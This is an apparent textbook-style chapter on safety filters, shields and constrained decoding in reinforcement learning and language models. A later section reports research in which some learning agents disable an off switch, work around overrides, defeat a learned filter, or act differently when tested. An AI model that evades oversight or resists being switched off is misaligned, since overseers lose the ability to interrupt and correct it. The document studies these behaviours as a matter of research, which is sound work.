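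They then trained agents on four tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a point around three obstacles to a goal, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They trained each TD3 agent seven times and tested every trained policy from ten random starting seeds. Putting the filter in the policy rather than the environment gave a slightly better average return on the pendulum and a clearly worse one on the other three tasks. All returns on these tasks are negative, and those closer to zero are better. On the quadrotor, the average was −66.3 with the filter in the policy and −49.4 with it in the environment. Several runs with the filter in the policy never converged. With A2C, the two arrangements performed identically, as the theory predicts.

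Markgraf and colleagues conclude that a flat critic hinders learning only when the critic is very accurate, whereas a rank-deficient Jacobian always affects the updates. But a flat critic can stop training completely. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a run in which the filter, placed in the environment, mapped 55 per cent of the action range to a single action. The critic's estimates varied by less than 0.001 over the whole range, including the part that the filter left unchanged, compared with 1.14 in a healthy run. The critic can become this flat if much of the action range collapses to one action early in training, before the critic has learned that actions matter.

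### Penalising the correction

The usual repair subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the filter acts:

penalty = w ‖p − e‖²,

where w is a weight that the designers choose. With a limit of 1 and a weight of 0.1, a proposal of 1.2 costs 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004, and a proposal of 4 costs 0.1 × 3² = 0.9. The rewards now differ, and the agent does better by proposing less. The incentive weakens close to the limit, though. Lowering the proposal slightly saves 0.6 per unit of speed at 4 but only 0.04 at 1.2.

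The penalty also changes the agent's goal. Because it is part of the reward, the critic adds up the penalties an action will lead to later, and the actor learns to avoid states in which the filter tends to act. In theory, this needn't change the agent's behaviour, because an agent that always proposed exactly what the filter would have executed would behave the same way and incur no penalty. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore expect an optimal penalised policy never to trigger a correction.

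Real agents are less precise, partly because they vary their actions at random to explore. If an agent's proposals scatter around the limit with a standard deviation of 0.5, half of them exceed it, and at a weight of 2 the average penalty is 0.25 per step. The agent can avoid this penalty by staying away from places where the useful actions lie near the limit, even though the filter would have kept it safe there.

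The building task may show this effect. The agent had to keep the indoor temperature near a target while spending little on electricity, and the filter enforced limits on the temperature and the battery's charge. Without a penalty, the filter intervened about 17 times in each test run, and the TD3 agent averaged a return of −16.1. With a penalty weight of 1, the filter never intervened, but the average return fell to −23.1. The runs varied widely, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

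Penalties can increase the number of interventions. For A2C in the navigation task, a penalty weight of 2 raised the average from 57 to 100 interventions per test run, and the return fell from −19.5 to −56.1. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the poor results on this task to the difficulty of weighing safety against performance. The penalty depends on the size of the corrections, not their frequency, so an agent may also reduce it by lingering in front of an obstacle while the filter makes a small correction at every step.

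Other agents did much better with the penalty. Without it, A2C failed to balance the pendulum, with a return of −177.1 and 170 interventions per run. A penalty weight of 0.5 raised the return to −24.6 and cut interventions to fewer than one per run.

### Repairing the filter inside the policy

Adding a penalty to the reward does not fix the problem with the Jacobian, because the critic's gradient still has to pass through it. The penalty must reach the proposal by another route. One method adds the squared correction at the current step directly to the actor's loss. This pulls an unsafe proposal towards the boundary but not past it, and it ignores future corrections.

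Markgraf and colleagues therefore propose a *penalty critic*, a second critic that estimates the total future penalty for each proposal. The actor learns from the task critic through the projection and from the penalty critic directly. In their illustrations, the penalty critic's signal moved the proposal past the boundary into the interior of the safe set.

The table gives average returns with TD3. For each repaired version, it shows the best result among the four weights tested (0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2).

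| Task | In environment | In environment, penalty | In policy | In policy, current correction penalised | In policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Once repaired, the filter in the policy did better on average than the penalised filter in the environment on three of the four tasks. On the quadrotor, the penalty critic came within 1.5 points of the penalised filter, a small gap when returns varied by more than 10. In statistical tests, at least one of the two repairs matched or beat the penalised filter in the environment on every task. Choosing the best of four weights after the fact overstates the performance of all the repaired versions, but about equally.

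Which repair worked better depended on where the best action lay. In navigation, an obstacle always stood between the start and the goal, so the best safe action was usually on the boundary of the safe set, and penalising the current correction was enough to reach it. In the other tasks, safety and performance were often aligned, so the best action could lie well inside the safe set, and the penalty critic did better.

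Training with the filter in the policy took 3 to 12 times as long, mostly because the software had to compute a Jacobian for every projection. Markgraf and colleagues consider the unpenalised filter in the environment a strong default, especially when a good penalty weight is hard to find.

### Dependence on the filter

When an agent trains with the filter in place and no penalty for reckless proposals, nothing in its training discourages them. It can propose full speed towards a wall and rely on the filter to brake. The problem appears only when somebody removes the filter.

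Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested their simulated drones both ways. The table gives the average return out of 250.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

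At low weights, the policies could hardly fly without the filter. At a weight of 10, the average return was the same with and without the filter, but it varied far more without it, and even these policies broke constraints when the filter was removed. A weight of 1 gave the best return with the filter but left the agent almost completely dependent on it, so designers have to decide in advance whether they will keep the filter.

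In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) train humanoid robots in simulation with a control barrier function filter, then deploy the policy without it, because the robots' limited computing power and noisy sensors make the filter hard to run on them. They add two terms to the reward. The first is a penalty proportional to the amount by which a proposed action breaks the barrier condition, so the incentive to reduce a violation does not weaken as the violation gets smaller, as it would with a squared penalty. The second grows with the size of the correction but never exceeds a fixed maximum, which keeps one extreme proposal from overwhelming the task reward.

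They compared four kinds of training on a simple navigation task with obstacles, using 1,000 random layouts. The table gives the percentage of layouts in which the agent reached its goal.

| Training | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor extra reward terms | – | 51.4 |
| Filter only | 98.8 | 38.7 |
| Extra reward terms only | – | 91.9 |
| Both | 99.0 | 92.7 |

An agent trained with the filter but without the extra reward terms did worse when the filter was removed than an agent that had never had one. The filter had prevented collisions during training, so the agent could not learn from them. The extra reward terms accounted for most of the agents' ability to succeed without the filter. Adding the filter to those terms during training raised unfiltered success by only 0.8 percentage points, or about 4 points with random disturbances to the motion, although it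 also prevented training collisions and sped up learning.

With the combined method, a real Unitree G1 humanoid also avoided obstacles and climbed steps 30 centimetres high without a filter. But the filter still helped the navigation agent, which failed in about 7 per cent of layouts without it and 1 per cent with it.

An agent's dependence on the filter matters less if the filter stays in place during deployment. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) treats using the same filter in training and deployment as essential. Its robots are trained for a competitive "touchdown game", and because they experience the consequences of each override during training, they learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides.

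### The proof that filtering need not reduce performance

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that an agent trained with a safety filter can do as well as the best policy that never breaks the constraints, if the filter is permissive enough and stays in place after training. Many researchers have assumed that a filter inevitably limits how well an agent can perform.

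In the proof, an action is safe only if it is certain to keep the agent within the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever. A *perfect filter* ensures that the executed action is always safe and leaves safe proposals unchanged. Any safe action can replace an unsafe one under this definition, so both a projection and a switch to a fallback can qualify.

Together, the two conditions mean that the filter's possible outputs are exactly the safe actions. For any function Q of the executed action,

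the maximum of Q(x, filter(x, p)) over all proposals p = the maximum of Q(x, a) over all safe actions a.

The filter replaces each unsafe action with a safe one and leaves safe actions unchanged, so the agent can execute any safe action but no unsafe one. The best achievable return therefore satisfies the same equations as it would for an agent restricted to safe actions. These equations have only one solution, so the best return is the same in both cases. If training brings the agent within ε of the best return in the filtered environment, the return from its executed actions is also within ε of the best safe policy's return.

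The two-wheeled robot shows why this works. A policy trained without the filter proposes (2, 2), and the robot veers left. A policy trained with the filter learns from the veering to propose 1 for the right wheel, and the robot drives straight. The policy may still propose 2 for the left wheel, which the filter reduces to 1, but the executed action is the best one available. Similarly, the robot that stalled in front of the disc never proposed a sideways velocity that the filter permitted. If reaching the goal earns enough reward, the best filtered policy proposes that velocity.

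The nearest safe action can be a bad correction, but an agent that has learned how the filter behaves can choose its proposals accordingly, so filtering does not have to distort its intent. Aliasing does not lower the best achievable return, because it affects only unsafe proposals and the agent can always propose the safe action directly.

The theorem requires several conditions:

- A perfect filter exists, and its behaviour does not change over time.
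- The rewards are bounded, and neither they nor the laws of motion change over time.
- Every training episode starts in a state from which the agent can stay safe.
- The learning algorithm would converge without the filter. The appendix to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) adds that the algorithm's own requirements, such as suitable step sizes and enough variety in the actions it tries, must still hold with the filter in place.

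Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulations. In the first, a small car had to reach a goal among four pillars, and in the second, it had to circle quickly inside a square wall. One filter simulated up to 100 steps ahead to check that the car could still come to a stop. With this filter, the agents broke no constraint in five training runs on each task. On the first task, their final returns matched those of agents trained without a filter. On the second, they earned higher final returns and learned substantially faster because the filter kept the car from wasting time on crashes.

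These results support the theorem, but the tasks were favourable because a stopped car is safe. Both filters also replaced unsafe actions with a fallback, so the experiments did not test projection, which the theorem covers.

### Finite training, cautious filters and incomplete rewards

The theorem describes the limit that training approaches, but Oh and colleagues leave open how quickly an agent reaches it. A filter can speed up learning, as it did for the circling car. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that drones trained with filtering and safe starting states reached 80 per cent of their final return ten times faster than with standard training, although each step took about five times as long to compute. But the run that stalled with the flat critic never found the best policy available to it. After training with the filter in the policy and no repair, TD3 agents on the quadrotor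 still triggered about 200 interventions per test run.

Some good behaviour is also hard to discover. A robot stopped at the middle of the flat wall described earlier, 3 metres from its goal, has to travel 2 metres sideways to reach the corner, which takes it to about 3.6 metres from the goal. If its reward depends on getting closer, each step of this detour is penalised at first, and the robot may need a lot of random exploration to learn that the detour is worthwhile.

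The requirement of a perfect filter excludes many filters in use. Control barrier function filters and the racing drivers' minimal filter, for example, start correcting well before the agent is about to leave the largest safe set. Engineers also tend to use simplified safe sets that leave out some safe states, because the exact set is too hard to compute. For these filters, the same proof shows only that the agent can match the best policy the filter allows. If a filter is so cautious that it only lets a car stand at the roadside, training will produce a car that stands there. Making the filter more permissive isn't always an option, because a filter that treats unsafe states as safe lets the agent fail. In the experiments, agents trained with a second filter, which relied on a learned estimate of safety, broke constraints, though less often than agents trained without a filter.

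The theorem also measures performance only by the reward. In the task with the pillars, the agent earned reward for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it, and the constraint required it to stay 2 centimetres away from each pillar. A policy that rushes past at that distance can be optimal. If the pillars were people, the designers would want the car to slow down and leave more room, but neither the reward nor the constraint reflects that preference. A correction penalty would not reflect it either, because it measures only the distance between two actions.

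## Shields that replace an agent's action, and what the agent learns

The agents in the previous section set speeds and thrusts, so a filter could measure how far each proposed action was from the nearest safe one. An agent that picks from a short list, such as left, right and wait, usually has no measure of distance between its actions, so designers need another rule for choosing the substitute. Filters for these agents are usually *shields*, which software builds from a formal specification of what must never happen.

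An agent may learn to work around a shield, or it may go on proposing the same blocked action forever. The outcome can depend on whether the learning algorithm credits a result to the action the agent proposed or to the one the shield substituted.

### From a specification to a shield

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) explain the method with a hot-water tank. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and up to 1 litre flows out each second whether the valve is open or closed. The valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change, to limit wear. An agent opens and closes the valve and learns by trial and error to save heating energy. The designers don't need to know how energy use depends on the water level, because the shield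 enforces only the rules about the level and the valve.

The designers write these rules in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "at the next step" to ordinary logic. Software turns the rules into an automaton, a set of states with transitions between them, in which any violation leads to an error state. A second automaton, the *abstraction*, describes roughly how the tank can behave. It covers only what matters for the rules, which in this case is how much the level can change each second.

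The software then combines the two automata into a game. In each round, the environment picks any change in level that the abstraction permits, and the shield's side picks open or closed. The environment wins if the game ever reaches the error state. The software excludes every state from which the environment could force a win. An action is safe if it always leads to one of the remaining states. These states are a finite version of the safe set described at the start, which also excluded states that make a later violation unavoidable.

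The tank's game has 602 states. The resulting shield prevents the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would bring the level to 100, which the rules forbid. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds of maximum outflow would empty a tank that held 3.

Alshiekh and colleagues require *minimum interference*, which means that the shield forbids an action only if it could endanger safety. They prove that their shields meet this requirement. After any blocked action, a violation could occur in some environment that fits the abstraction, whatever the agent did next. The shield's interference is therefore minimal only relative to the abstraction. If the designers had assumed an inflow of up to 3 litres per second, the shield would block the valve above 90 litres, even if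 the real inflow never exceeded 2.

The proof also covers only the actions that the shield blocks, not the ones it executes instead. A newer measure has a similar gap. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) compares shields by how safe they keep the agent and by the share of actions they allow, but a shield can allow nine out of ten actions and still block the only one that leads to the goal.

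### Picking the substitute

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. If it acts before, it gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. This is called masking, and it means the shield never has to replace the agent's action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that applies such a mask at every training step in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds where an agent moves from square to square.

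A shield that acts after the agent has to replace unsafe actions. In the basic design by Alshiekh and colleagues, the substitute is an "arbitrary but fixed" safe action. The tank's valve has only two settings, so blocking one leaves only the other. When several safe actions remain, the choice among them can determine whether the agent ever reaches its goal.

Alshiekh and colleagues therefore also let the agent rank several actions. The shield executes the highest-ranked safe action and chooses for itself only if all of them are unsafe. The ranking determines the replacement, as distance does in projection, but has the advantage of reflecting the agent's own objective. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent uses Q-learning, so it already has a value for every action and the best permitted one is easy to find.

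Alshiekh and colleagues tested rankings with a robot that had to visit two regions of a 15 by 9 grid in order, without hitting a wall or a moving opponent. Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe proposals found the best path. Agents that submitted one action, or that received penalties, settled on a worse path. Better substitute actions may not explain the whole difference, because rankings also speed up learning. After an unsafe proposal, the algorithm could update the values of up to four actions if the agent had ranked three, compared with two if it had proposed only one.

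### Counting deviations over time

Shields corrected electronic circuits before they corrected learning agents. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) aims to enforce a few critical rules on a circuit too complex to verify. Interference is harder to define in that setting because one correction can make another necessary later.

Their main example is a controller for the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never be green at the same time, both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a moment before green switches from one road to the other. Suppose the farm road is green and the controller wrongly gives the highway green as well. The shield can turn the highway back to red, which changes one light, or turn both red, which changes two. A filter that changed as few lights as possible would leave the farm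 road green.

Bloem and colleagues instead limit how long the shield may deviate. A *k-stabilizing* shield may alter the output for at most k consecutive steps after an error. For these rules, they can build a shield with k = 1, which must hand back control at the next step. The shield cannot determine which of the two permitted outputs the controller should have given, so it must allow for either. If the controller next gives the highway green, this is legal after red for both roads but illegal straight after green for the farm road. The shield must therefore turn both lights red, although this is the larger change at the time.

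A traffic light controller was given a deliberate bug that switched the green light straight from the farm road to the highway. The shield turned both lights red for one step, then let the controller's next output through unchanged.

For some rules, no shield can guarantee a limit on how long its output will differ from the original system's. Suppose a circuit must commit to one of two output patterns forever, and its first output fits neither, so the shield has to pick one. If the circuit then follows the other, the shield must override it at every later step because of that single initial error.

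Even when such a shield exists, a second error during the recovery period switches it into a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer limits its deviations. *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (2019) reports that later researchers criticised how poorly these shields handle bursts of errors and proposed minimising the deviation at each step instead. It also describes shields that minimise the deviation over a chosen number of steps.

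All these definitions count how much the output changes, but a small change can have a large effect. Bloem and colleagues also tested a shield on an arbiter, a circuit that decides which component may use a shared data connection. Once a burst of four transfers starts, nothing else may start until it ends. A planted bug made the arbiter miscount and start its next burst one step too early. The shield suppressed the start signal, but the arbiter's internal state still recorded the burst as under way, so the arbiter sent no new start signal until the burst would have ended. The shield waited for a new signal in the meantime. Changing one signal for one step therefore caused the whole burst to be lost, although the rules would have allowed it to start one step later.

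### When "stop" is the substitute

In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) measured how much the choice of substitute action matters. Their agent could move up, down, left or right on a small grid, or stop. It earned 50 for reaching the goal, lost 50 for a collision and lost 1 for each step. They trained it in one layout and tested it in another without retraining. In the first test, new obstacles blocked the learned route. In the second, a gate on the route stayed closed until the third time step.

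One experiment compared a shield that replaces every unsafe move with "stop" to a predictive shield. The predictive shield checks whether the agent's policy is safe for the next N steps. If it isn't, the shield copies the agent's action values for the nearby squares and simulates many moves with the shield in place. It credits each simulated result to the move the agent proposed, so the value of walking into an obstacle falls. The agent then chooses its move using the updated copy. The results table gives the number of steps taken divided by the fewest possible, averaged over several starting squares.

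| Method | New obstacles | Closed gate |
|---|---|---|
| Shield that substitutes "stop" | never arrives | 1.000 |
| Predictive shield, N = 0 | never arrives | 1.073 |
| Predictive shield, N = 1 | 1.062 | 1.058 |
| Predictive shield, N = 2 | 1.046 | 1.050 |
| Agent retrained in the new layout, no shield | 1.000 | 1.354 |

With the first shield, the agent never got past the new obstacle. It stopped there and kept proposing the same move, much like the robots that stalled under a control barrier function. Looking one step ahead was enough to find a way round.

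At the gate, plain stopping gave the best result, because the agent waited and went through as soon as the gate opened. Jin and colleagues point out that this was luck. If the gate had stayed closed until the seventh step or later, the agent should have gone round, but the first shield would have kept it waiting. Whether stopping is a good substitute therefore depends on what happens later.

Prediction takes time. In the gate layout, each move took 0.94 seconds with N = 1 and 0.75 seconds with the simpler shield. Prediction also works less well with moving obstacles. An obstacle that can move one square per step could be in any of 25 squares after three steps, more than half of the grid.

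### When the executed action differs from the policy's choice

Jin and colleagues wanted the agent to take the shield into account. Other designers may want the agent to ignore overrides, for example when they come from a person who can switch it off. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) work out which learning algorithms adapt to overrides and which ignore them.

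The usual model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. It assumes that the agent executes whatever its policy chooses. Langlois and Everitt's *modified-action Markov decision process* adds a modification rule,

P(a | π, s),

which gives the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. A shield is one such rule. Others include a supervisor's interruptions, a worn motor and the errors introduced by compressing a policy to fit on a small chip. The rule can depend on the whole policy, so it also covers a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting it act.

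Q-learning keeps a table with a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state. After every step, it moves the entry for the executed action a towards

reward + γ · max Q(s′, a′).

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over all actions a′, and the discount factor γ is how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. The modification rule doesn't appear in this expression. An override changes which entry the algorithm updates, but not the value the entry approaches, because the reward and the next state follow from the executed action. Taking the maximum also assumes that the agent will be free to execute the best action next time.

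The table therefore converges to the correct values for a world without overrides, and the agent learns the best policy for that world. Langlois and Everitt prove this on the condition that the agent keeps executing every action in every state. A shield that always blocks an action breaks this condition, so the algorithm never updates that action's entry. The agent may then propose the action forever or never again, depending on the entry's initial value.

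*Black-box reward maximisation* runs the policy, adds up the rewards and looks for changes to the policy's parameters that raise the total. Evolution strategies, for example, try random variations of a policy and shift towards those that score well. The total includes the effect of every override, so the policy that maximises it is the best one for the modified world, though the search may get stuck before finding it.

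Sarsa, another common algorithm, replaces the maximum in Q-learning with the value of the agent's next action. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two versions. *Virtual Sarsa* uses an action drawn from the policy and, like Q-learning, ignores overrides. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action the agent actually executes next, so its value estimates account for possible overrides of later actions but not of the current one. For some modification rules, empirical Sarsa has no stable solution.

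### A shortcut that is blocked 95 per cent of the time

An agent at a fork can take a shortcut or a detour. The shortcut gives a reward of 10 immediately, but a supervisor overrides that choice to "wait" 95 per cent of the time. Waiting gives no reward and leaves the agent at the fork. The detour gives a reward of 10 on the fifth step, and the supervisor never overrides it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the detour is worth 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.56.

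One attempt in 20 goes through, and Q-learning then records that the shortcut pays 10. After the other 19, it records only that waiting leads back to the fork, where the best action is worth 10. It therefore values waiting at 0.9 × 10 = 9. Since 10 is the highest of the three values, the agent keeps proposing the shortcut. Its real return V satisfies

V = 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.9 × V,

which gives V = 0.5 / 0.145, or about 3.45. This is little more than half of what the detour would earn. In 77 per cent of episodes, the agent is still waiting after five steps, when the detour would already have paid.

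If the algorithm instead credits each result to the proposed action, the value of proposing the shortcut falls to 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.9 × 6.56, or about 6.11. The detour is worth more, so the agent takes it. Black-box maximisation also chooses the detour, because it compares the real returns of 3.45 and 6.56.

| Algorithm | Value of shortcut | Value of waiting | Value of detour | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
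| Q-learning, executed action recorded | 10 | 9 | 6.56 | 3.45 |
| Empirical Sarsa | 10 | 3.10 | 6.56 | 3.45 |
| Q-learning, proposed action recorded | 6.11 | 5.90 | 6.56 | 6.56 |

Empirical Sarsa correctly learns that waiting is worth little, but it still values the shortcut as if the next attempt would succeed. It would do better if the agent made the choice one step earlier, before reaching the shortcut. Its estimate of the value of arriving there would then be correct, at about 3.45, and the agent could turn away.

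If the supervisor blocked fewer than 84 per cent of attempts, the shortcut would be the better choice, and all these algorithms would propose it.

The first row also shows a problem with ranked substitutes. Waiting ranks second, so if the shield always blocks the shortcut and executes the next action in the ranking, the agent never leaves the fork. Waiting is only a good choice if the agent can take the shortcut next time. One fix is to exclude blocked actions from the maximum in the update as well as from the agent's choice. The value of waiting then falls to 5.90, and the agent takes the detour.

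*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends that the critic learn from the executed action and not only from an unsafe proposal. Recording only the executed action gives the critic accurate values for actions but no information about how often the shield will replace them. In the previous section, the filter was part of the environment, so the critic learned the value of proposals and the agents could learn to work with the filter.

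Alshiekh and colleagues have the algorithm update both the executed action and the blocked proposal. The executed action gets the reward that followed, and the proposal gets either the same reward or a penalty. If the proposal gets the same reward, the agent can come to depend on the shield, as agents in the previous section came to depend on their filters. A penalty discourages unsafe proposals but doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop making them, so the shield must stay in place after training with either method.

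### The off switch and the whisky

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, designed two small worlds in which something interferes with the agent's actions. In the first, the agent must go through a corridor to reach a goal worth 50 points. One square has a 50 per cent chance of holding the agent there until the episode ends, and the agent loses 1 point per step while it is held. The agent can take a longer route to press a button that disables this interruption. The designers want it to leave the button alone, because the interruption represents people switching off a warehouse robot to prevent a collision.

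In the second world, a flask of whisky stands on the way to a gold coin worth 50. Drinking the whisky earns 5, but afterwards the agent moves at random 90 per cent of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold. The designers want the agent to walk round the flask.

Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms on slightly changed versions of both worlds. They shrank the whisky world to a four-by-two grid and biased the random moves away from the gold, since random movement does less harm on a small grid. The table shows what each trained policy tended to do at its first opportunity.

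| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no |
| Evolution strategy | yes | no |

None of the algorithms behaved as the designers wanted in both worlds. Q-learning left the switch alone because it calculated its route as if nothing could interrupt it, so the longer route past the button had no benefit. For the same reason, it drank the whisky, calculating that it would collect 5 and then walk straight to the gold. The evolution strategy and empirical Sarsa accounted for both kinds of interference, so they avoided the whisky but also disabled the switch.

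Leike and colleagues had found the same contrast between Q-learning and Sarsa. They attributed it to Sarsa evaluating the policy it is following and Q-learning evaluating the best policy it could follow. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it evaluates its own policy and still ignores overrides. An algorithm's response to overrides depends on whether its values include the effect of the modification rule.

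Small changes to an algorithm can also matter. Leike and colleagues mention that Rainbow, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, quickly learns to avoid the whisky if each update uses three steps of experience instead of one. The extra steps include some of the agent's drunken moves.

Language models that have not trained in these worlds do not necessarily show the same pattern. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave text versions of the worlds to four models from 2025 without telling them the goal. All four scored close to the estimated maximum in the whisky world. In the off-switch world, Qwen3-235B-Thinking also had a nearly perfect safety score, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption square for an item to collect. It walked onto the square on purpose and, when interrupted, concluded that it had picked up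 the item. Leaving a switch alone is therefore weak evidence that an agent accepts being switched off.

### Whether an agent should ignore corrections

Langlois and Everitt suggest that designers can choose algorithms that ignore overrides, because this makes agents easier to control. An agent whose values don't reflect overrides gains nothing by preventing them. An agent that does adapt to overrides can avoid them by moving to a state where they no longer apply, such as by pressing a button that disables them, or by changing its policy so that it doesn't trigger them. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter. They also found that direct reward maximisation can teach an agent to behave differently when a supervisor is testing it.

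Ignoring corrections also keeps the agent's aims visible to anyone who reads the log. The agent at the fork, for example, proposes the shortcut every time. An agent that adapts to corrections can be much harder to read, because its proposals can suggest the opposite of what it is optimising for. In one of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, three actions gave rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the modification rule favoured whichever actions the policy made unlikely. Q-learning always proposed the best action and averaged a reward of −0.46. The evolution strategy proposed the worst action 65 per cent of the time and the best only 2 per cent, and averaged 0.55.

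Ignoring corrections also has substantial disadvantages. The agent at the fork loses almost half of the return it could have had, and the supervisor has to override it 19 times on average before an attempt gets through. Ignoring corrections also prevents an agent from learning to avoid damage to itself, as in the whisky example.

An agent that keeps trying can also get past an unreliable safeguard. Suppose the shortcut is dangerous and a supervisor stops 95 per cent of attempts. If the agent tries at every step, the chance that at least one attempt has succeeded after 60 steps is about 95 per cent. An agent that had adapted to the corrections would have taken the detour and never tried the shortcut. Ignoring corrections is therefore safer only if the correction is reliable or somebody acts on the repeated proposals. If the correction never fails, the agent never experiences the blocked action,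 so the proof that Q-learning ignores the correction no longer applies.

Designers can treat different overrides differently. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would avoid the whisky if the algorithm recorded the action the agent chose before the whisky changed it. The algorithm would then treat the random moves as part of the environment, but could still treat interruptions as changes to the agent's actions. Similarly, designers could record the proposed action when a permanent shield intervenes and the executed action when a person does. The agent would learn to work around the shield but would have no reason to avoid the person. This requires the override to depend only on the current state and what the policy chooses there. If a supervisor inspects the whole policy before intervening, the algorithm cannot treat that supervisor as part of the environment.

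## Language models confined to a format one token at a time

The shields in the previous section blocked one action out of a handful. A language model picks from tens of thousands of tokens, hundreds of times in a single answer, and software can remove the forbidden ones before each pick. The finished answer then always fits the required format, but its meaning may change. The software checks only whether a token is permitted now, and a permitted token can lead to a point where the format rules out every likely continuation.

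### Tokens, grammars and masks

A language model produces text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one token, either by sampling according to these probabilities or by taking the most probable one (*greedy decoding*), adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Programs that read a model's output usually need it in a strict format, and a single missing bracket can make them fail. One common format is JSON, which stores data in named fields. A *schema* lists the fields and the values each may hold, and a *grammar* is a more general set of rules that define which texts are valid, such as the rules of a programming language.

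To enforce either, a parser follows the text as the model produces it and works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text. A *token mask* removes all other tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest, like the action masks described earlier. For example, if a field called "sentiment" may hold only "positive", "negative" or "mixed", then after the opening quotation mark the mask leaves only tokens that begin one of those words. Preparing the masks for a new grammar takes time, but the method in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) made this step almost 18 times as fast.

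The mask permits the end-of-text token only when the text is complete, so every finished text is valid, but a text may never finish. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) mentions outputs that keep opening brackets without closing them, and *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes endless repetition, which is more common in smaller models. Like the filtered robot that circled an obstacle forever, the model takes only permitted steps but never reaches the end.

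### Why masking is not the smallest change

Suppose a model starts its answer with token A with probability 0.9 and token B with probability 0.1. The ending it produces is valid with probability 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. Both tokens can lead to a valid text, so the mask doesn't change their probabilities. It changes only the ending, where it removes 99 per cent of the probability after A.

*Conditioning* on validity gives a different result. It is like sampling whole answers from the model and discarding the invalid ones, so the valid answers keep their relative probabilities. A valid answer starting with B is ten times as probable as one starting with A, and remains so after conditioning.

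| Complete answer | Model alone | Masking | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with a valid ending | 0.009 | 0.9 | 0.091 |
| B with a valid ending | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.909 |
| Invalid | 0.901 | 0 | 0 |

To say which method changes the model less, we need a distance between probability distributions. The usual choice is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of a new distribution q from the original p,

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x)),

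where the sum runs over all complete texts x. It is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Let Z be the total probability that the model gives to valid texts, here 0.009 + 0.09 = 0.099. For any q that produces only valid texts,

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p conditioned on validity) + ln(1/Z).

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the other is zero only if q is the conditional distribution. Conditioning therefore projects the model's whole distribution onto the valid texts. The conditional distribution's divergence from the original model is ln(1/0.099), or about 2.31 nats.

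*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that each step of masking adds ln(1/m) to the divergence, where m is the total probability of the tokens that the mask allows. The first step adds nothing. The ending adds ln(100), or 4.61, after A and ln(1/0.9), or 0.11, after B. Masking produces A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, so the total divergence is 0.9 × 4.61 + 0.1 × 0.11, or about 4.16 nats.

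Each mask makes the smallest possible change to the probabilities of the next token, but these changes don't add up to the smallest change overall. Robot filters have the same weakness when they keep every correction small without accounting for the rest of the task.

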